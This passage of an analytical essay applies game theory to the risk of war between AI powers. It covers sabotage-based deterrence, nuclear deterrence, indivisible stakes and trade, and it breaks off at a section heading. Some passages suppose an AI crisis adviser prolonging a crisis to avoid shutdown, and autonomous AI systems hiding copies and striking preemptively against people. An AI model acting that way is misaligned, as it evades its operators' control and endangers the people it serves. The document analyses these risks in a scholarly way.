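A state that fears a rival's AI project could damage the project without starting a full war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

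Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the reasoning. A rival that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and everyone may be in danger if it doesn't, so other states can't safely wait. They could secretly degrade the rival's training runs (the computing work that produces a model) or physically damage its data centres and other infrastructure. Because each state knows that the others would do this, none should dare to try for a monopoly.

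The arithmetic shows why a declining state might carry out the threat. Suppose the two sides currently split the prize evenly, so that the status quo is worth 5 to each if it lasts, and a peaceful decline is worth 1.9 to the declining side. Sabotage reduces the declining side's payoff by 0.5, leaving it with 4.5 if the sabotage prevents the decline and 1.4 if it fails. Sabotage is then better than accepting the decline whenever its chance of success is above about 16 percent. This calculation leaves out retaliation, which could change the answer completely.

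Mazarr, who works at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a stronger objection to bombing than to covert interference with training runs, which might require hitting far fewer targets. His doubts about timing apply to both kinds of attack. Intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to act. A state might also hope to reach superintelligence before anyone struck and then use it to block the attack, in which case the threat would encourage it to hurry.

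He also thinks that Hendrycks and colleagues have the Cold War backwards. The threat of mutual destruction discouraged war because neither superpower could hope to disarm the other by striking first. MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy. Each government would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity and might mistake an ordinary advance for the final one.

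Mazarr expects AI power to shift gradually. He thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps and advance faster in some fields than in others. New discoveries will need testing, and new products will need factories. He says neither the American nor the Chinese government currently acts as though it faces a sudden, decisive defeat. American officials think they are ahead, and most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a long competition in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

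Gradual progress is reassuring only if it is slow enough. In the model, yearly steps of 0.06 were safe and steps of 0.075 were not, although neither looks like a sudden leap. Many small improvements could add up to a large shift within a year or two.

### Fearon's reply: a lead is not enough to conquer a nuclear power

In a 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that people have greatly exaggerated how much AGI could shift the military balance between major powers. He uses "AGI" for anything from today's models to superintelligence. He thinks AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons created, so even a state with an enormous lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

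He begins by explaining that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. Before them, a state had to defeat the enemy's army first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of the United States', and its economy is tiny beside either. It would once have been helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Even with its huge advantage in wealth and weapons, the United States hasn't been able to make North Korea stop its nuclear programme.

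Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An AI lead that multiplies a country's output or improves its drones makes the country stronger in a conventional war, but doesn't necessarily help it in a conflict between nuclear powers.

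AGI could cancel this effect by making possible either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Suppose the defender has 200 weapons, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. The defender can also add decoys. A cyber attack might disable the defender's command system for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered. The defender can make such a cyber attack much harder by keeping its critical computers disconnected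 from outside networks.

Defending against missiles looks harder still. Missiles can change course at random, and even a superintelligent computer can't predict those changes without the physical information that determines them. If missile defences did become excellent, a frightened state could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or place weapons on the seabed. States already look for ways around missile defences. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, is partly a response to American ones.

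Fearon accepts that he can't rule out every imaginable AGI capability. If AGI could control the minds of generals or whole populations, his argument would fail, although nuclear deterrence would then be among the smaller problems. He objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, the only sensible policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere. Racing to build it first wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with it.

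In the model, a secure arsenal limits how much the declining side can lose later. Suppose its chance of winning a conventional war falls to 0.2, but the threat of retaliation still protects vital interests worth 0.4 of the prize each year. From next year, it can then count on a total of 4 instead of 1. Peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to it, so it has no reason to attack. If the rival also has nuclear weapons, the cost of a war is probably well above 4 anyway.

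The reply is persuasive about conquest but less reassuring about the transition, because a state has to put its countermeasures in place before its rival can exploit a weakness. Fearon acknowledges that how quickly and how well countermeasures work depends on politics and organisation, and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. He guesses that a planned nuclear first strike remains unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

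Nuclear weapons also do less to protect interests that a state wouldn't risk nuclear war to defend. Fearon says whoever first exploits AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power. AI-guided targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that expected to lose its hold on such a place might still be tempted to fight early, even if it didn't fear being conquered.

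### When leaders believe in a decisive lead

A government may attack a rival because it wrongly believes that AGI is about to give that rival decisive power. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect AGI to do than on how fast the technology advances.

A leader could doubt that a rival will gain a decisive lead and still attack. Suppose the leader thinks their country's odds of victory may drop to 0.2 and will otherwise stay at 0.5. Peace is worth up to 4.6 if the odds stay at 0.5 and 1.9 if they drop, while war is worth 4. The leader therefore prefers war once the chance of the drop is above 22 percent. This assumes that the leader is neutral about risk and that waiting for better information means missing the chance to act.

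*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise at RAND. Participants first received intelligence that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. Their views on the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. These were discussions with no real war at stake, so they are only suggestive evidence of what a president would do.

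Mueller points out that deterrence usually works, and that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy its methods and put them to better use. He doesn't conclude that war is likely. But states have launched disastrous wars out of strategic desperation, as Japan did in 1941, and Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly. He considers large attacks easier to deter than small or covert ones. A state whose computers fail may not know it was attacked, and a saboteur who expects to remain hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. A small attack can also grow into a war if the victim discovers who did it.

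Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has limited influence over this, because AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims when seeking investment. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. It seems wrong to keep leaders ignorant of a technology that could change the world, but leaders convinced of its power may be more willing to attack.

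### Actors without nuclear weapons

Most states have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's reply is much less reassuring for them. Their ability to resist invasion still depends largely on the size and quality of their armed forces and on their allies. He cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A large lead in AI might similarly help a state conquer a weaker neighbour.

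Such a neighbour could seek protection from a nuclear ally, if it trusts the ally to take the risk. It could also try to build nuclear weapons, but its enemies would have a new reason to attack before it finished. Fearon thinks AGI might make nuclear technology easier to obtain, which could help some of these states but would also spread nuclear weapons more widely.

Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. He adds that if both sides are good at breaking into military computers, neither can be sure that its own systems will work, which makes starting a complicated operation riskier. The period before the defender catches up is more dangerous, because a state that could disable its enemy's communications while keeping its own secure might gain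 a large but temporary advantage and be tempted to strike first.

Firms rely on governments for protection. An AI company in a nuclear-armed country benefits from that country's deterrent against invasion, but a nuclear threat is hardly a credible response to a stolen model or a damaged training run. The deterrent also doesn't protect the company from seizure by its own government. Mueller mentions in passing that AI companies might even attack their commercial rivals, and says that most of what he writes about deterring states would also apply to AI companies.

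Autonomous AI systems are the hardest case. Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger from artificial entities that act on their own. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening what an opponent can't bear to lose, and an AI system may have no cities or population. If it can run as copies in many places, the bombing of any one copy may not matter much to it. Hidden copies could protect it from a disarming strike, as submarines protect a state, but to deter an attack it would also need some way to hurt the attacker. If it had neither protection nor a means of retaliation, the original model of preventive war would fully apply. People who expected the system to overtake them would have a motive to attack it early, and the system would have a motive to act before they did.

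### Making an attack less worthwhile

States that can't stop power from shifting could at least make a preventive attack less likely to succeed. The RAND report Clark quotes recommends dispersed and reinforced data centres with spare capacity, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Mueller notes that a country has to pay for such measures in advance, and that they may slow its own progress. They also help little if they leave other weak points for an attacker to target.

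*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a US strategy based on resilience. "Rideout" means getting through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster, whatever course the transition takes. The strategy mainly calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled military capabilities. The United States wouldn't aim to win the race or to slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller draw inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

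In the model, both parts seem necessary. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the leading state protects its data centres so well that sabotage has only a 10 percent chance of success. Its rival would no longer think sabotage worth trying. But the rival would still expect the same decline, so it would still value war at 4 and a peaceful decline at 1.9. Unless nuclear weapons made war unbearable, protecting the data centres could leave war as the rival's better option. The second part makes the shift in power smaller, because a state that can counter new weapons as they appear loses less when its rival acquires them. The danger would fall most if both powers did this, but the strategy is written for only one of them.

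Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. A state that expected a steep decline would have reason to break such a promise. Mazarr accepts that these promises would not be enough and treats them as a starting point for other confidence-building measures. The resilience he recommends would make the promises easier to believe, because each side would gain less from a surprise attack.

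## When is there no deal that both sides prefer to war?

If one of the simple model's assumptions fails, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to war, and better information may then make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain and Germany before the Second World War. British leaders were at first unsure what Hitler wanted. As they learned more, war looked harder to avoid, because he would not settle for the most that Britain would concede in the long run.

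### Stakes that rivals can't split

An indivisible stake is a disputed good that either loses its value when shared or can't be shared at all. The usual textbook example is a throne, and Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility* uses the question of who is king. Rival faiths may see a holy site as indivisible, and rival AI powers might see sole control of the long-run future the same way.

When the thing in dispute can't be divided in a way both sides accept, a payment can often make a deal possible. In Slantchev's example, two sides dispute territory worth $10 billion. A would rather fight than accept less than $4.5 billion, and B would rather fight than accept less than $2.5 billion. Suppose that all the value lies in an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion, and that neither can be shared. Whichever side got only the river would rather fight. But if A took the oil, left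 B the river and paid B $1 billion, A would end up with $7 billion and B with $3 billion, and both would be better off than in a war.

Money works less well when the dispute is about a principle. In the talks to end the Korean War, the Americans wanted every North Korean prisoner to choose whether to go home, and the North Koreans wanted all of them sent back. Letting half of the prisoners choose would have satisfied neither side's principles. The two sides eventually agreed on essentially the American position, without dividing the issue.

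Leaders can also make a stake indivisible on purpose. A government that declares a city eternal and indivisible, and requires a referendum before anyone can give up part of it, makes its demand harder to refuse. If its rival does the same, their commitments are incompatible.

### The lottery reply

Two sides that can't share a prize can still draw lots for it. Suppose A would win a war over a holy site with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1 of the site's value. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A lottery that gives A the site with probability L is worth L to A and 1 − L to B, so both prefer any lottery with L between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. This range is 0.2 wide, just as it would be if they could divide the site. (Figures in this section without a named source are illustrative.)

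Powell's argument is more general. War is a kind of lottery in which each side wins with some probability and both suffer losses from fighting. A lottery with the same odds and no fighting must be better for both, even if they like risk. In the earlier example, where A had a 70 percent chance of winning and each side valued a share of the prize at the square of its size, no division satisfied both. But a lottery for the whole prize at those odds is worth 0.70 to A and 0.30 to B, compared with 0.60 and 0.15 from war.

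Whichever side loses the draw would rather fight than accept the result, and both know this beforehand. The loser would hold nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.3 to B or 0.5 to A. Powell concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, since a better outcome than war exists but the loser can't credibly promise to respect it. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves two firms the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. For the lottery to work here, B would have to forfeit more than 0.3 by breaking its word, and A more than 0.5.

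### Why some scholars take indivisibility more seriously

Powell shows that a better mechanism exists, but people may refuse to use it. Few believers would let a coin toss decide who owns their holiest place. In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, Toft (2001) argues that the chance of ethnic violence depends largely on how the two sides think about territory. Negotiations fail when a minority demands sovereignty over the land it occupies and the state regards that land as indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these conditions holds, and very unlikely if neither does.

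A state that makes a concession to one region could lose much more than that region is worth if other regions then demand the same, and the region may be too poor to compensate it. Russia's two wars in Chechnya since 1994 fit this pattern. Chechen leaders had declared independence, and Moscow, which governed some twenty other ethnic republics, had reason to fear that others would follow.

National or religious belief can also lead people to value a stake over a longer period. If a site yields 1 a year and a war means losing 2, the loss is a fifth of the site's total value at a discount factor of 0.9, but only a fiftieth at 0.99. Almost any finite loss looks small to someone who gives every future generation equal weight. An AI power that cared about the very long run might reason the same way.

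Offers of compensation can even make matters worse. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Some participants refused to compromise on the disputed issue however much their people would gain, including 46 percent of the settlers when the issue was giving up land.

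The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group considered a bare compromise, such as an Israeli withdrawal from 99 percent of the West Bank. Another considered the same compromise with a material benefit added, such as $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third considered a compromise in which the adversary also gave up something it held sacred. In the settlers' case, the Palestinians renounced their claim to a right of return.

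The material benefit reduced support for violent opposition among people who didn't treat the issue as sacred, but increased both anger and support for violence among those who did. A sacrifice by the other side had a calming effect. Among the Palestinian students who held the issue sacred, for instance, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, although it didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

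*What Sustains Wars*, a later review of research on people's will to fight, likewise warns that efforts to buy off committed adversaries could backfire. But neither finding shows that compromise over sacred stakes is impossible. Ginges and colleagues measured attitudes to imaginary deals, and participants responded to the right kind of concession.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* gives more direct evidence that deals can exist even there. Representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The elements that both publics favoured included unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone, which lets people share the use of a site without settling who owns it. However, the study compared deals with the status quo rather than with war, and leaders may not want a deal that both publics would accept.

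### Which AI stakes are indivisible?

Most of what AI powers might compete for is easy to divide. They can split space into regions, energy into units and computing capacity into chips or hours of use. Much of the long-run future can be divided too, if controlling part of it means deciding how to use a share of its resources.

Two rivals can't both have a decisive strategic advantage, because whoever has it can dominate everyone else. They could agree that neither will seek it, or let one have it in return for a promise to share the gains. But the other side has little reason to trust a promise from a power that nobody can resist, unless something else holds that power to it. Political offices are also hard to divide, though the problem is milder. *Indivisibility, Fairness, Farsightedness and their Implications for Security* suggests that indivisible shares of power and income may be one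 reason why so many civil war settlements aren't credible.

The loser of a lottery for a holy site keeps its army and can attack years later. In a lottery for decisive power, the loser could fight back only until the handover, so the dangerous time is between the draw and the handover. The two sides would have to make that interval very short, or give control of the handover to a mechanism that neither could stop.

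Some rules are also hard to divide. If one power wants to ban a dangerous kind of AI everywhere and another wants to build it, a ban in half the world may achieve almost nothing. The second power could still accept compensation for giving up its plans, provided the first can check that it has done so.

### Who would gamble on total victory?

The appeal of such a gamble depends on how much an actor gains from having more resources. Ignoring the damage that war would do, the table shows the smallest certain share of all available resources that each kind of actor would accept instead of a chance of winning everything.

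| How satisfaction depends on the share held | Instead of a 50% chance of everything | Instead of a 90% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily up to a tenth of the total, then levels off | 5% | 9% |
| Rises with the square root of the share | 25% | 81% |
| Every unit counts equally | 50% | 90% |
| Rises with the square of the share | 71% | 95% |

An actor that is fully content with a tenth of the resources gains nothing from the rest. To it, an even chance of winning everything is only half as good as a certain tenth, so it is worth the same as a certain 5 percent. An equally strong rival that valued every unit equally would accept 50 percent instead of fighting. The two would therefore need only 55 percent to avoid a war, leaving 45 percent to share even if fighting did no damage.

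This makes a great difference to people facing a much stronger AI system. In the earlier example, a system that would win 99 percent of the time and valued every unit equally held out for 98 percent. If a tenth of the total satisfied it fully, and war would reduce its satisfaction by 1 percent, it would accept 9.8 percent.

Nobody knows which of these descriptions would fit an advanced AI system. A system that wanted only a tenth might still seek much more, to stop others from taking that tenth later. Modest goals make a deal easier to find, but the system must also be able to trust others to keep it.

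### Spite and unforgivingness

The model also assumes that each side cares only about its own results. A spiteful actor also values its rival's losses, which partly make up for what it loses itself by fighting. Suppose each side subtracts s times the other's result from its own. The width of the bargaining range then shrinks from cA + cB to

(cA + cB) × (1 − s) / (1 + s).

With costs of 0.1 each, the range is 0.20 wide without spite and about 0.07 wide when s is 0.5. When s is 1, each side cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, and the range disappears. If only one side is spiteful, the width is (cA + cB) / (1 + s), so some deals remain possible unless that side cares only about harming its rival.

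Clifton and colleagues also describe unforgivingness, the tendency to punish a rival indefinitely rather than accept any settlement except the one you prefer. In the lottery example, both sides would accept any chance of winning for A between 0.5 and 0.7 if they could bind themselves to the lottery. But if A will accept only 0.65, B will allow only 0.55, and each will punish a refusal indefinitely, they fight. They act as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to.

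Clifton and colleagues consider the extreme forms quite unlikely, at least at first sight, because such an agent would have to lose nothing it values in a conflict. An AI system with almost any other aim would lose something it could use, such as hardware or time. In their account, milder forms matter more because they narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, which makes it easier for secrecy, mistrust or clashing demands to cause one.

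Training might accidentally produce AIs that accept a loss to inflict a larger one on a rival. Suppose two AI agents would each score 10 in a game, but one can give up 1 point to reduce the other's score by 3. It then wins 9 to 7. A developer who keeps whichever agent scores higher will keep the spiteful one, even though both agents scored less than 10. Selection for spite should be weaker in a large population, because an agent that gives up points to hurt one rival falls behind all the others.

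Clifton and colleagues compare this with research on how evolution can favour spite and aggression towards outsiders. They also worry that an AI system might learn from human behaviour without correcting for biases that make people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. They suggest that developers identify and remove training environments that reward such preferences, provided this doesn't make the agents less competitive. Developers could also test specifically for conflict-prone behaviour.

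### Leaders who gain from war

In an earlier example, rulers gained from war while their citizens bore all the losses. Powell shows that a government that shares in the losses may also choose war if victory would help it stay in office.

Suppose state 1 has a 60 percent chance of winning a war against state 2, and fighting would destroy 20 percent of the disputed resources. State 1 as a whole would accept any share above 48 percent, and state 2 would concede up to 68 percent. But two factions compete to govern state 1. Whichever holds office keeps 80 percent of the state's resources and gives the other faction 20 percent to prevent a revolt. The governing faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in office under peace and a 90 percent chance after a victory. If the state loses the war, both factions get nothing.

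War is worth about 0.36 to the governing faction, and peace is worth half of the share the state receives. The faction therefore needs the state to receive a share of at least 0.71, more than state 2 will concede. If victory raised the faction's chance of staying in office to only 70 percent, the faction would accept a share of about 0.60, and the two states could reach a deal.

The opposition can expect only about 0.12 from the war, so it would promise the governing faction 0.36 out of a settlement of 0.68 and keep 0.32. But once in office it would have no reason to hand over more than a fifth of the 0.68, or about 0.14. The country therefore goes to war with another country because its own two factions cannot trust each other.

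AI could make this problem worse. A leader with an automated army needs fewer citizens to fight and may face less resistance at home. An AI system advising on a crisis might also gain by prolonging it, if it expected its operators to switch it off afterwards. Any settlement would then have to suit both the AI system and the state it served.

### When peace costs more than war

Slantchev counts the costs of an armed peace among the causes of war. These costs add up over the years. Suppose a prize yields 1 a year, and the two sides together spend 0.2 a year on weapons. At a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 10 in total and the weapons cost 2, so an armed peace leaves the two sides 8 to share. A war that costs 1.5 in total and lets the winner disarm for good leaves 8.5, so no division of the 8 can give both sides at least what they expect from war.

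With these figures, a deal is possible only if weapons cost less than 0.15 a year. Patience again makes a deal harder to reach. At a discount factor of 0.95, spending 0.075 a year already costs as much as the war. Powell adds that the range of possible deals shrinks further if arming to attack gives a state an advantage over one that arms only to defend itself.

President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, though he didn't start a war with it. He apparently believed that deterrence would work, but in a letter to his secretary of state that Powell quotes, he feared that its indefinite cost "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

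According to Slantchev, similar reasoning helped persuade Mao to enter the Korean War. If American forces reached the Chinese border, China would have to stay permanently ready for war while trying to recover from its civil war.

Powell treats costly peace as another commitment problem. If both sides could trust each other to disarm, they would have the whole 10 to share. Inspections that cost 0.05 a year would still leave 9.5 if they let both sides disarm. An AI arms race could absorb far more than a fifth of what the rivals produce, in which case reliable inspections would be worth a great deal to both.

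The argument for war also depends on victory ending the arms race. In a multipolar world, the winner would still have to arm against the remaining powers. If beating one rival cut military spending only from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, war would leave 10 − 1.5 − 1 = 7.5, which is less than the 8 from an armed peace. The incentive to fight in order to disarm is therefore greatest when only two powers remain.

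## Does trade keep the peace, and would it do so between AI powers?

The commercial peace is the claim that trade and investment between rivals make war between them less likely. People who defend a multipolar world often rely on it, but the phrase covers several different arguments, and advanced AI would not affect them all in the same way. (Worked figures in this section without a named source are illustrative.)

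### How trade could prevent a war

The most familiar argument counts lost trade among the losses from war. In the running example, A has a 70 percent chance of winning, A would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the prize by fighting and B 0.15, and the bargaining range runs from 0.60 to 0.85. If each side would also lose trade worth 0.15, A would accept as little as 0.45 to avoid war, and B would concede up to the whole prize. The range would more than double in width, from 0.25 to 0.55.

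How much trade a country would lose by fighting a partner depends on how easily it could replace that partner. If trade with a neighbour is worth 10 a year and other partners could replace only 2 of that, a war would cost the country 8 a year in lost trade, compared with 2 if they could replace 8. A country that trades with the whole world may therefore lose little trade by fighting any one partner.

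Economic ties can also help a government show that it means what it says. In the earlier example of the gamble on weakness, A and B had even odds of winning a war, which would cost A 0.10. B was either tough, with a war cost of 0.05, or weak, with a war cost of 0.30. Suppose A and B split the bargaining range evenly once A has decided which type B is. A tough B then gets 0.525 if A recognises it. If A takes it for weak, A demands too much, they fight, and B gets 0.45. A weak B gets 0.40 if A recognises it and 0.525 if A takes it for tough. Convincing A that it is tough is therefore worth 0.075 to a tough B and 0.125 to a weak one.

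If a tough B would lose 0.05 by closing the border for a month and a weak B would lose 0.15, only a tough B would do it. A can then tell the two apart, and there is no war. The signal fails if closing the border hurts both types equally, since a weak B has more to gain from being thought tough. Two countries with no trade to interrupt would have to prove their resolve some other way, which might be more dangerous.

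Another argument, which depends less on trade than on what kind of economy the two sides have, is that modern wealth is hard to steal. An invader can take a coal mine more or less intact, but the value of a software company lies mostly in people who can leave or refuse to work. Suppose conquest would destroy half of the prize in the running example. War is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.25 to A and nothing to B, so the bargaining range runs from 0.25 to 1.

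### What Angell predicted

The idea that trade keeps the peace is much older than the evidence for it. The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in the mid-eighteenth century that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace" (quoted in Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, *Make Trade Not War?*, 2008). He reasoned that trading nations come to depend on each other because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. In 1795 Immanuel Kant predicted that a spirit of commerce, which he considered incompatible with war, would eventually take hold in every nation. Governments have sometimes acted on the idea. Britain and France signed a trade treaty in 1860 partly to calm tensions between them, and preventing another world war was a main aim of European economic integration.

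The best-known version of this argument is *The Great Illusion*, which the British journalist Norman Angell published in 1910. Angell argued that conquest no longer made the conqueror richer. If Germany annexed a province, the farms and factories there would still belong to the residents, and the average German would gain nothing. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the resulting financial panic would ruin German banks too. Angell also observed that investors trusted the bonds of small, weakly armed countries such as Belgium more than Germany's, which would have been unlikely if prosperity depended on military power. People often misremember the book as a forecast that the great powers would never fight again, which looked absurd when the First World War began four years later.

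The illusion in Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* was the belief that war paid. Angell thought governments might well go to war while they still believed this, and he wrote the book to change their minds. Before 1914 he publicly denied having said that war was impossible.

The First World War supports Angell's claim about profit, since it left even the winners poorer and in debt. But it refutes the more optimistic belief that leaders will keep the peace whenever war would destroy much of their trade. Germany and Britain traded heavily with each other and fought anyway. German leaders also feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong to defeat, and trade does little to ease that kind of fear, as the arithmetic below shows.

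### What the statistics show

Most statistical studies use yearly data on pairs of countries to test whether pairs that trade more have fewer militarised disputes, which range from displays of force to full-scale war. The results are hard to interpret because many of the same factors affect both trade and conflict. Friendly countries trade more and fight less, and neighbours both trade and fight more.

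The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett did the most to establish the modern case for the commercial peace. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), they found that trade, democracy and membership of international organisations each substantially reduced the chance of a dispute between 1885 and 1992. The effects were not confined to the Cold War. In estimates from the same line of research, a dispute was 38 percent less likely when the ratio of trade to GDP and its recent growth were both one standard deviation higher. Democracy in both countries made about the same difference.

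Katherine Barbieri, however, concluded that closer economic ties often went with more conflict, in work from 1996 onwards that began with the period from 1870 to 1938. Other critics had pointed out that a peaceful year is usually followed by another, so the yearly observations aren't independent. Russett and Oneal (1999) replied to Barbieri and these critics in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*. Using data from 1950 to 1992, they concluded that trade still reduced conflict.

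Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, compared two ways of measuring a country's trade with a partner. Barbieri's measure divides that trade by the country's total trade, while the more usual one divides it by GDP. A country with a GDP of 100 that trades 2 with its neighbour and 4 in total has a trade share of 50 percent, although it would lose very little if the neighbour closed the border. A more open country of the same size that trades 10 with its neighbour and 50 in total has a share of only 20 percent, but it has five times as much trade to lose. Gartzke and Li found that disputes became more likely as the trade share rose and less likely as trade rose relative to GDP. Barbieri's result may therefore partly reflect the behaviour of countries that trade little with anybody.

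Peace may also cause trade, rather than the reverse. *Causes of Peace* tested this for 1885 to 1992 by checking whether changes in trade came before changes in conflict. It found that trade did reduce disputes, especially those in which soldiers died.

Martin and fellow economists distinguished trade with a potential enemy from trade with everyone else. They started from Fearon's problem of private information and let countries negotiate in whatever way suited both best. In their model, a dispute is less likely to turn into a war if the two countries have more to lose by fighting each other. Trade between them increases that loss, while trade with other countries reduces it by giving each of them alternative trading partners.

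They tested this on nearly 224,000 yearly observations of country pairs from 1950 to 2000. To limit the influence of conflict on trade, they used trade figures from four years earlier. The effects were largest for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. On their estimates, the average chance of a military conflict between two such countries in 2000 was

- 4.46 percent as things were;
- 4.81 percent if the two countries had traded with each other only as much as in 1970;
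- 3.41 percent if they had traded with the rest of the world only as much as in 1970;
- 3.67 percent if both kinds of trade had stayed at 1970 levels.

Thirty years of globalisation had therefore raised the risk between near neighbours by about a fifth. The effect was tiny for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart. Their theory also implies that globalisation makes a worldwide war less likely, because countries couldn't replace lost trading partners if everyone were fighting.

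Martin and colleagues' results conflict with Barbieri's, even after allowing for differences in measurement. If trade with a neighbour discourages war and trade with outsiders encourages it, countries that do a high share of their trade with each other should be more peaceful, at least if they are neighbours. Martin and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because Barbieri didn't take account of distance.

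### A test from the history of aviation

The best recent study, *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses changes in trade that had nothing to do with politics. It covers pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014, when air freight became much cheaper compared with shipping. This helped some pairs far more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq has to travel about 14,000 kilometres, while a plane flies less than 3,000 (CSIS, *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*). Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so cheaper flights changed little for them. If trade grew faster between pairs like Lithuania and Iraq, and their relations also became more peaceful, friendship between their governments is unlikely to explain both.

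Feng and colleagues found that when bilateral trade doubled for this reason, the probability of a militarised conflict fell by roughly 30 percent. The conflicts that did occur were less intense, and governments were less likely to regard each other as strategic rivals. The Soviet Union's decision to open its airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, provided a second test with a similar result. (Christopher Meissner, one of the study's authors, also co-wrote the account of it for CSIS, a research institute in Washington.)

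This effect is much bigger than the one in the simulation by Martin and colleagues. For the typical pair of close neighbours in their data, bilateral trade relative to GDP rose by 154 percent between 1970 and 2000, which lowered the risk of conflict by only about 7 percent in the simulation. At 30 percent for each doubling, the same increase would have lowered the risk by about 38 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different samples and measure trade differently. But Martin and colleagues also found a much stronger effect of bilateral trade when they used outside sources of variation, such as European tariff preferences for poor countries, which suggests that the simpler estimates are too low.

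There is now fairly good evidence that trade between two countries makes conflict between them less likely. This evidence is much less informative about wars between great powers, which are so rare that the estimates mostly describe smaller clashes. An average over thousands of pairs of countries also may not hold for two rivals that each want to lead the world.

### Markets rather than trade

Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, found that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests made disputes between countries less likely, and that these factors explained the peace others had attributed to democracy. The finding about development fits the argument about wealth that is hard to steal, because developed countries gain less from taking land. Free capital markets could also help a government send costly signals, since investors leave when it makes a threat.

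*Commercial Peace Update* (2005), a blog post about an earlier presentation of Gartzke's results, reports an objection from a reader, Kerim Can. The data on economic freedom ran from 1970 to 1995 and mostly covered the Cold War, when countries with similar economic policies also tended to be on the same side. Greece and Turkey came close to war more than once, and Can thought they backed down because they feared the United States rather than the financial markets. If he was right about such cases, a superpower was keeping some of the peace that appears in the statistics as an effect of capitalism, and a multipolar world might have no power able to do the same.

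### Trade that both sides expect to lose

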